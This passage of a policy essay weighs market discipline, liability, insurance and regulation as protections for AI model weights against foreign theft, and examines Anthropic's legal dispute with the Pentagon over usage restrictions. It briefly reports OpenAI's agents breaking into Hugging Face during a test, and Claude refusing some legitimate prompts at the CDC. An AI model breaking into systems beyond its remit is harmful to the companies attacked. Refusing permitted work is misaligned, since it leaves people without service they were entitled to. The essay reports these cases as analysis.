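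He also expects regulated companies to win over their regulators. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to deal with its problems, and Kahn concluded that the airlines' influence over the board was so strong that the only effective solution was to abolish it. AI companies could gain similar influence over a security regulator, which could then write rules that the largest developers already meet and newcomers can't afford to follow.

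Thierer thinks ownership is worse, because officials can use a stake for purposes unrelated to why they took it. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. He fears that officials with similar power over an AI company would try to influence what its models tell people. When the administration later moved to take 5% of OpenAI, he called it "a troubling move" in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*.

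The economist Tyler Cowen argues that nationalisation would lose the United States the technological arms race, according to a summary by TBPN Digest (2026). He points out that private companies built the strongest models even in China, where the state is much more powerful. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, also opposes public ownership. The industry group NetChoice calls equity stakes a "Trojan horse for partial nationalization". *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, objects to federal part-ownership of companies that influence what Americans read and believe.

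These are serious objections to state ownership, but they are weaker against a rule that every developer must guard its weights. Thierer himself prefers "generally applicable regulations" to ownership, and he never discusses foreign states stealing models in his essay. Defenders of market discipline need to show that customers, investors, courts and insurers already punish weak security enough to protect against a hostile state. They can also argue that companies adapt faster than regulators, and that several competing developers are harder to cripple than one.

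### Customers and investors

Investors react to breaches, and how strongly depends on what the intruders take. Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003), in *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches*, studied American companies whose breaches were reported in newspapers in the late 1990s. Share prices fell by more than 5% on average when intruders accessed confidential data, but did not fall significantly otherwise. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, found that attacks hurt companies when the attackers took consumers' financial information, and had little effect when they didn't. In 2018, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that companies lost about 0.8% of their value in the first week, averaged over many kinds of incident.

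Even a 0.8% fall in value is a large loss for a leading AI company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), so a fall of that size would cost them about $7.7 billion. That is nearly twice what the company lost from a theft in the invented example above. But investors can react only to a theft they hear about. If there is a 20% chance that the theft of a model becomes public, the expected fall is about $1.5 billion. Past breaches may also be a poor guide, because most involved customer records and hardly any involved an asset like model weights.

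A company still faces financial punishment for a breach when the attacker is a state. In 2017 intruders stole the records of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, and its shares lost about a third of their value in little more than a week. American prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities. But Equifax had to tell people that it had lost their records, while the theft of a model doesn't leave millions of victims with a right to be told.

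Anthropic has had less freedom to keep cyber incidents secret since it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material, unless the attorney general decides that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. This should help investors learn about thefts, but only those the company has discovered.

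Anthropic had already warned buyers about the danger in its share-offering document. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the document's 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these include intrusions by foreign states, people who get jobs at the company under false identities, and outsiders who pressure employees into handing over data. Investors still bought $81 billion of shares, the largest public offering on record. They may have weighed the danger and accepted it. But they can't learn from a list of dangers whether Anthropic guards its weights better than OpenAI does, so they can't easily reward the more careful company.

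Shareholders who wanted stronger security would also have trouble insisting on it. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. That arrangement also protects the founders from shareholders who want them to hurry.

Customers have even less reason to punish the theft of a model, because the model works just as well afterwards. Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a few large customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and any of them could demand better protection, though probably for their own data first. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers disappointing. He attributes this to causes unrelated to how well Anthropic guards its weights: OpenAI's impressive new model, users' dislike of some of Anthropic's models, problems with how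 one of those models retained data, and perhaps the season.

Investors also seem to have forgiven a lapse in access control. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. The $965 billion valuation followed about five weeks later. Investors may have judged sensibly, since nobody appears to have taken the weights, but the episode offers no sign that they punished the company.

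### Courts

If a company had to compensate everyone its stolen model harmed, it would have a reason to spend as much on security as the public wants. To win a case, though, a victim would probably have to prove that the attacker used that model and that the developer had been careless. The developer could answer that the real cause was the attacker's crime. American courts rarely let people sue foreign states, which gives victims a strong reason to sue the developer instead. But a foreign intelligence service would be trying to hide the evidence they need, and their own government may want to keep it secret too.

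Even a successful plaintiff can collect only what the company owns. Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care. Anthropic can pay for more than most companies can. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before the share offering, according to thezvi. It also owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. After a catastrophe it might be able to pay much less, because lenders and investors would probably not give it more money.

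For smaller disasters, the difficulty of proof probably matters more than the limit on what the company can pay. In the invented example without a floor on risk, a theft cost the company $4 billion and everyone else $36 billion. If victims always won but the company could pay them only $16 billion, it would spend $782 million on security, and the remaining risk would be 1%. If the company could pay everyone in full but victims won only one time in twenty, it would spend $535 million, and the risk would be 3.4%, not much better than the 5% it would accept with no liability.

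### Insurers

Insurers could influence a company's security before an attack by inspecting its defences and charging more if they are weak. But large state attacks have made insurers nervous. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software that was aimed at Ukraine but spread to companies around the world. It hit more than 40,000 computers at Merck, an American drug company, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in May 2023 that this exclusion didn't apply to a cyberattack on a civilian company far from any fighting, and the insurers still contesting the claim settled in January 2024.

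Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has told its members to write clearer exclusions. Since 31 March 2023, specialised cyber policies sold there must exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. This exclusion may not cover the theft of a company's weights. A spy who quietly copied them wouldn't stop a country from functioning, though an insurer might argue that losing the best model had damaged the country's security. The exclusion would much more clearly cover an attack that used the stolen model to shut down a national power grid.

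Insurance may do little about the theft of weights. Cyber policies generally pay to restore systems and settle claims, but they usually exclude the value of a stolen trade secret. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the largest disasters. A company without cover bears more of its own losses, which should make it more careful, but the public loses the insurer as an outside inspector with money at stake.

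### Microsoft's failure and what followed

Microsoft had strong commercial reasons to keep Chinese spies out, because it sold security products and its customers trusted it with their email. It also had ample money and expert staff. In 2023, hackers associated with the Chinese government still got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

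The hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016, and they used it to forge proof that they had logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key, but it stopped replacing keys in 2021 after replacing them by hand contributed to a major outage. The stolen key was meant only for personal accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for organisations' accounts too. The State Department discovered the intrusion with the help of detailed logs for which it paid extra, and it told Microsoft, which hadn't noticed. When the board published its report, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

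The failure was largely an incentive problem. The board found that other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, so private companies could have done better without secret help from the state. Investors did little to punish Microsoft for the failure. Its share price rose by more than half in 2023, mainly because of enthusiasm for AI. Customers had reasons to be angry, but a large organisation can't easily move its email and files to another supplier.

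Microsoft then made substantial changes that no statute required. It announced a security programme in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024, when its chief executive told staff to put security first whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company tied part of its senior executives' pay to security and made security part of every employee's performance review. By September 2024 it reported that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the programme. It had also moved the kind of key the hackers had stolen into specialised hardware that replaces keys automatically.

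Thierer's side can fairly count this as a company correcting itself, but the broadest changes came a month after the board published its findings. Microsoft corrected its public explanation of how it lost the key only after the board repeatedly questioned it. A public investigation gave customers much of the information they needed to put pressure on the company. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so customers might not get a similar account of a theft from an AI company.

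Foreign states kept breaking into Microsoft's systems and products. In January 2024 the company discovered that Russian intelligence had been reading some of its senior leaders' email. In July 2025 Chinese groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, that the company's first fix had not fully closed. Neither case shows that the reforms were useless, because the Russian intrusion began before most of them and customers run the affected version of SharePoint on their own servers. But even with the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working on security, Microsoft was still repairing its products while foreign services attacked them.

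### Whether companies adapt faster than regulators

Governments usually make AI law slowly. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that California didn't pass SB 53, its frontier AI transparency law, until September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. When officials do act quickly, they may act unpredictably. After the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, because other developers might hesitate to release their next model.

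Legislation can still work even if it is slow. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) argued in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. He was replying to Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI and had mocked Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. Legislators don't have to foresee every method of attack, because they can require a level of protection and let companies decide how to reach it.

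Companies respond quickly to problems they can see. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic found that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But the contractors' way in had been open for several weeks, and, as with Microsoft, someone outside the company noticed first. A foreign intelligence service would try harder than a few contractors to stay hidden, so even a fast response might begin only after it had stolen the weights.

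Speed also matters less for secure chips and shielded data centres, which take years to prepare. Market pressure would have to be strong enough for a company to start long before customers heard of any theft.

### Several developers instead of one

Thierer likes a decentralised industry mainly because it prevents any one group from controlling information. Having several developers can also limit the damage from an attack. If a saboteur ruins one company's training run, its rivals can keep working, whereas a country with a single national project could lose everything at once.

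Unlike a saboteur, a spy needs only one success. Suppose an attack on any one developer, whether for sabotage or theft, has an independent 20% chance of succeeding.

| Number of developers | Chance that sabotage cripples all of them | Chance that a spy steals at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 59% |

Four companies are much harder to cripple than one, but a spy is also much more likely to steal a model from at least one of them. With these invented numbers, a single project could be nearly three times as likely to have its model stolen as each company, and the overall risk of theft would still be no higher than with four companies. The spy doesn't need to rob the leading company either. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the one with the weakest security probably has a model almost as good as the best.

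This calculation assumes that a state attacks all four companies. RAND expects the most capable states to reserve their OC5 operations for a few targets, so a state might attack only one AI company this way. Its chance of getting a model would then be no higher than against a single project with equal security, though it could still choose the company with the weakest security.

The benefit against sabotage may also be smaller than the table suggests, because rival developers share suppliers. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on cloud computing with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to figures thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI also rents computers from Amazon and Microsoft. An attacker who deeply compromised one of these providers might damage several developers at once.

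### What AI companies did in 2026

The best evidence for trusting AI companies is that they gave up revenue and time for safety several times in 2026. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and added security controls. In a September policy statement, it promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard sufficiently. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

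OpenAI gave up a release that customers would have paid for, so the promise did constrain it somewhat. But the company was mainly responding to its own models' behaviour. A developer is publicly embarrassed when its model breaks into another company, but spies try to leave no evidence that would embarrass it. OpenAI also remained under pressure to release models, and by November it was publishing test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

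Anthropic had moved in the other direction. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February 2026, removed an earlier pledge to pause if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic would now delay a model for safety only while it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That is a reasonable description of the race, but it also means that a company's promise to be careful can depend on what its competitors do, and a theft that wiped out Anthropic's lead could release it from the promise.

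Anthropic's earlier security promises also had limits. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes a previous version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed the attackers a dangerous model must be protected against. The list included criminals and states that used broad, untargeted techniques, but not sophisticated insiders or employees whom a foreign state had recruited or coerced. The company was open about these exclusions, and customers kept buying.

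Competition continued to influence Anthropic's releases. In September, days after Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was keeping back a stronger internal model, known as "Model 2", but wasn't slowing development broadly. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but spies can still try to steal it.

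Anthropic's share-offering document in October contained better evidence for the market case, because it showed that the company cared about more than speed. Anthropic revealed that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to better protect weights and other secrets against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It did this while preparing to sell shares, and it warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, as the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) also notes.

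On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is unclear how far this overlaps with the delay in the October document. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not gone well enough by January. Six weeks is a substantial part of the lead over Chinese models, which he puts at six to 12 months at most.

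The company also set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal, fixed more than 18,000 security problems and replaced some outside software with its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Dozens of people had already moved from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and well over 100 more were following. It is hard to tell from the number of fixes how much safer the weights became, because a skilled attacker may need only one remaining flaw.

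Investors didn't punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for some other reason. It isn't clear that market discipline caused the delay. The founders, whom other shareholders can't outvote, may have thought it was right, though Anthropic also courts business customers by stressing safety and may have had a commercial motive. If the founders' convictions were the main cause, the delay is better evidence for Anthropic's private governance than for market discipline, and the public can't count on every other developer to share those convictions.

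Amodei doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough. He wants binding rules for every frontier developer, including government power to block unsafe models. Such rules could also help Anthropic by making its competitors accept delays that Anthropic has already chosen.

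## Who should decide how a militarily useful model is used

Even if every AI company became so secure that no foreign service could steal its models, someone would still have to decide which governments, firms and defenders get a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks. Better security would only make that decision easier to enforce. A software maker with early access can fix flaws in its products before attackers find them, while one without it stays exposed for longer. An intelligence service with access can break into other countries' networks. Whoever chooses the recipients is therefore partly deciding who gets protected and who gets attacked.

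### The release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers haven't yet discovered or fixed. It chose to give the model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software, and committed $100 million to helping them strengthen their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* stresses that Anthropic decided this on its own. No regulator could have required it to hold the model back or stopped it from selling the model to everyone.

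It is less clear what the US government knew beforehand. President Biden had ordered developers to report their largest training runs and share their safety measures, but President Trump rescinded the order, so federal officials depended heavily on companies' cooperation. Anthropic took part in voluntary testing by a Commerce Department centre and offered to help the government defend against models like Mythos, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By early June, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If the reports are right, the US government was probably using Mythos to prepare attacks,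 even though Anthropic had restricted the model to give defenders a head start.

Just Security considers Anthropic's choices reasonable but objects that the public had to rely on the company's goodwill. The next developer might sell a similar model to anyone, or publish its weights. The European Union's AI Act doesn't specify how much companies must reduce such risks, and neither California's nor New York's law lets a regulator stop a release. Just Security therefore proposes that regulators test the most capable models before release and pause any that exceed danger thresholds set in advance. Companies could still train and test models freely.

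This proposal would deal with a reckless general release, but it would have left much of the Mythos decision to Anthropic. The regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, and Anthropic didn't want to do that with Mythos Preview. The company could still have chosen by itself which firms got the model, and whether any of them were in allied countries that depend on American models.

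The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic conceded the main premise behind state control when it withheld the model, because it admitted that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. Anthropic did admit this, but a person can think a decision is too important for a company and still not want the president or the Pentagon to make it alone.

Two months later the government overruled Anthropic's judgement. The models that went offline in June 2026 included Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Officials believed someone had found a way round its safeguards, reportedly after a warning from Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify such broad restrictions. The government gave no public evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right. There was no settled procedure for the company's earlier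 decision to act alone or for the government's decision to override it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with a model it already had. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic was therefore willing to help the state attack computer networks, and the dispute was over other uses.

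In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei told Michael that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

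On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration, and cut it off from the Pentagon's contractors. He might instead use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

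On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. No American company had publicly received this label before, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the Californian case, thought the two threats contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. That isn't quite a contradiction, since a supplier can be both essential and unreliable. But she also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic "we are very close here", which is odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

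Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, with different results so far. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond and misapplied the first statute. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

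Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The law in the Californian case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain things, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

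Katsas's reading could also apply to the other leading developers, because they too train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that officials could use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the ban covers Pentagon work but not the rest of the federal government. Michael still calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and says the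 company won't let the military use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development. The restrictions he describes are broader than the two in the Californian court's record.

### Against a private veto

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, summed up the government's view when he said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) accepts that companies should be free to innovate, but says they shouldn't hold "private sovereignty" over national defence. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, thinks a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military can't plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

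The danger would be greatest in a crisis, because a commander who has built an operation around a model can't replace it quickly. According to the appeals court, an Anthropic executive once raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas military mission. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the court as saying that this left the Pentagon and its contractor unsure whether Anthropic might make the software stop working.

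There is little evidence that Anthropic could have done this. The Californian court found that the company had no access to Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, once it was in use. Anthropic also couldn't see what the military did with the model, and only the contract prevented the two prohibited uses. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court still thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. That is possible, but a customer can test an update before installing it, or wait until an operation is over.

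It is more plausible that a model would refuse an urgent military request that its trainers had not foreseen. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude caused a similar problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by refusing some prompts. Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem, but an army under attack might not have time to wait. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao, who voted with Katsas, called such a model "a fundamental black box" during the May hearing. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. This argument supports testing every supplier's model thoroughly, but gives little reason to single out the supplier that stated its restrictions openly.

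"Veto" is also too strong a word for much of what a company can do. If Anthropic declines to sell, the Pentagon can buy elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The word fits better when a company can switch off a model during an operation, or when nobody else has a comparable model, as may have been true of Anthropic's Mythos for a few months in 2026.

### Refusal as a check on the state

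A state that wants to act unlawfully needs people to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse. When Aschenbrenner preferred governments to companies as guardians of superintelligence, he counted on military officers to refuse such orders. But if an AI system does those officers' work and never refuses, that restraint disappears. A company that won't supply such a system restores some of it.

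"All lawful uses" offers less protection than it seems to. The government usually interprets the law first, in secret if the use is classified, and courts may not hear of it for years. The law may also permit something only because legislators thought it impossible. Amodei made this last point about surveillance. An agency may lawfully hold more scattered records about millions of people than it could ever pay analysts to read, but a model could connect them all.

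The Californian judgment is some evidence that the government needed a check on its power. Lin concluded that officials wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. The appeals court, despite ruling for the government under the other statute, said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions. However, her ruling concerns how the government treated a critic, and doesn't show that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance or weapons that kill without human control.

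Seventeen former senior national security officials have asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the designation was politically motivated and that companies can't keep promises about safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their brief. The signatories served under presidents of both parties, though the best-known served Democrats. Their worry about incentives is sound whatever their politics, because a developer that expects punishment for openly restricting its model may drop the restriction.

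This reading is weak because one company's refusal stops very little when others will sell. The harder Claude is for the Pentagon to replace, the more Anthropic's refusal both restrains the government and endangers military operations. Critics who call the veto dangerous therefore have to accept that it could also be an effective check, and its defenders have to accept the reverse.

A company's public refusal can be useful even if it does not stop the government, because legislators and voters learn what the government has asked for. They would not learn this from a quiet agreement with another supplier.

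### Reversing the roles

People tend to judge these powers by who currently holds them. Whether someone likes a company's right to refuse will depend on whether they trust Anthropic more than the Trump administration, so it helps to imagine the roles reversed.

| Who decides | Reckless company, careful government | Careful company, reckless government |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It can sell a dangerous model to anyone | It can refuse to help with unlawful surveillance |
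| The government | It can stop the sale | It can use the model as it likes and punish critics |
| Both must agree | The government can stop the sale | The company can refuse, but another supplier may agree |

A reckless company would be most dangerous when it released a model, a concern raised in Just Security. Its recklessness would matter less in military work, because a careful Pentagon could decline to use the model. But suppose a company made much of its money in a rival state and, to protect those sales, prohibited the Pentagon from using its model to defend American networks during a war. This would formally resemble what Anthropic did, since both companies would be restricting a lawful use. Many people who support Anthropic would probably want the government to override this company. They would then be defending Anthropic's particular restrictions, which may well be good, rather than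 a general right of companies to decide how their models are used.

A government power to pause model releases is more attractive if a careful agency holds it. An administration that punished Anthropic for criticism could use that power against a critic's newest model and cite secret evidence. Setting the thresholds for what counts as dangerous in advance would limit this abuse, and so would requiring the government to show its evidence to a judge.

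Requiring both the company and the government to agree does best in the table, but it blocks more useful uses than letting either decide alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would wrongly approve 10% of harmful uses and wrongly reject 10% of useful ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, only 1% of harmful uses get through, but 19% of useful ones get blocked. That trade-off may be good for releasing a powerful hacking model, since a delay of some weeks is usually tolerable, but it would be bad for a missile defence system that is needed immediately.

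The company's and the government's mistakes also have to be independent. A company that fears losing its government business tends to approve whatever the government approves. If it always does, its consent adds no protection, and 10% of harmful uses get through again. So if the government punishes companies for refusing, it can't count their agreement as a safeguard.

The timing of a company's refusal seems to matter more than whether one trusts the company or the military. A company should be able to decline a sale, or state its restrictions before the military depends on its model, and lose no more than the contract, but it shouldn't be able to interrupt an operation under way. The Boston Global Forum suggests contract clauses on the scope of use, audits, incident reports and remedies, which would let both sides settle much of this in advance. Congress could settle more by passing laws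 on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, since a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited.

### Copies that the government runs itself

One proposal is for the government to hold the model's weights and run it on its own computers. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that a government with its own copy controls the capability without depending on a company's usage policy or on the company staying in business, and that nobody can withdraw the model. He thinks open-weight models are the best way to achieve this because he believes they already match the leading closed ones.

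That belief is doubtful, given Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag. A few months matter a great deal for finding software flaws before someone fixes them, though they may not matter for drafting reports. An open model also gives the government no advantage over hostile states, which can download the same file. To get the best models, the government would need closed weights from companies like Anthropic or OpenAI, by agreement or legal compulsion.

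A government copy of the model would largely remove the fear of a shutdown during a crisis if it ran on government computers. A copy on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers would leave the military dependent on the cloud company instead. The dispute happened even though Claude Gov already gave the Pentagon much of this independence, as Anthropic couldn't see or change the deployed model.

The copy would include any restrictions the company had trained into the model. The government could retrain it to stop refusing requests, as a thief could, but would need skilled staff to check that the retraining hadn't damaged anything else. The government would also still depend on the company for better models. Without updates, its copy would probably fall behind the best Chinese models within months.

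Giving the government a model's weights wouldn't settle which uses are permissible. The contract might still prohibit mass surveillance, but the company would have no way to find out about a breach. People who see a company's refusal to allow certain uses as a useful check should therefore want a replacement, such as inspectors with security clearances who report to Congress or a court. Even those who see the refusal as illegitimate should want these inspectors, because a model can make the same mistakes on government computers as on a company's.

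Keeping a copy at a government site would also give spies another place to steal the model from. That site wouldn't necessarily be safer than the company's, since the NSA has lost its own hacking tools before.

A government with its own copy of Mythos Preview would have controlled only its own use of the model. Anthropic would still have had a copy, and would still have chosen which banks, hospitals and foreign governments could use the model.

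## Security rules and state help for companies that stay private

A government can leave frontier AI in private hands while ordering companies to guard it better and giving them some of the means that only states have. Orders address the incentive problem and help addresses the capacity problem, so a country that wants its AI companies to stay private may need both.

### How security rules work in other industries

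Companies in many American industries must already meet security requirements backed by checks and penalties. Mitch and colleagues compared several of these compliance regimes to see what might work for AI. Governments and industry bodies set them up for different reasons. In electricity and card payments, one careless firm could cause trouble for all the others. In chemicals and nuclear power, an attack could hurt many people outside the company. Defence contractors and cloud providers had to protect government data. The case for regulating AI companies because of hostile states is closest to the case for regulating chemicals and nuclear power.

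Nuclear power has some of the firmest rules. Nobody can run a reactor without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke it. Other regimes have had more trouble getting companies to comply.

| Industry | Who enforces the rules | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Department of Homeland Security | It didn't update its cybersecurity guidance for over ten years, and its legal authority expired in 2023 |
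| Electricity | An industry body, with federal backing since 2005 | Some firms didn't fully follow the standards while they were voluntary |
| Defence contractors with sensitive but unclassified data | The Pentagon | Contractors vouched for themselves, and audits in 2019 found basic safeguards missing |
| Cloud services for federal agencies | General Services Administration | Approvals took so long that some agencies used uncertified services |
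| Health care | Department of Health and Human Services | It lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while breaches and complaints rose |
| Payment cards | An industry council | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure firms got certificates |

Mitch and colleagues conclude that a working regime needs four things: an organisation with enough legal power, money and expertise, clear security requirements, independent checks, and consequences for companies that don't meet the requirements. The failures in the table mostly involve the organisation or the checks. For example, in the early years of the health-care rules, the department relied mainly on the organisations it regulated to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

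Regulators in these industries seldom use their strongest penalties. They usually tell a company what is wrong and set a deadline for fixing it, and they save fines and suspensions for serious, repeated or wilful failures.

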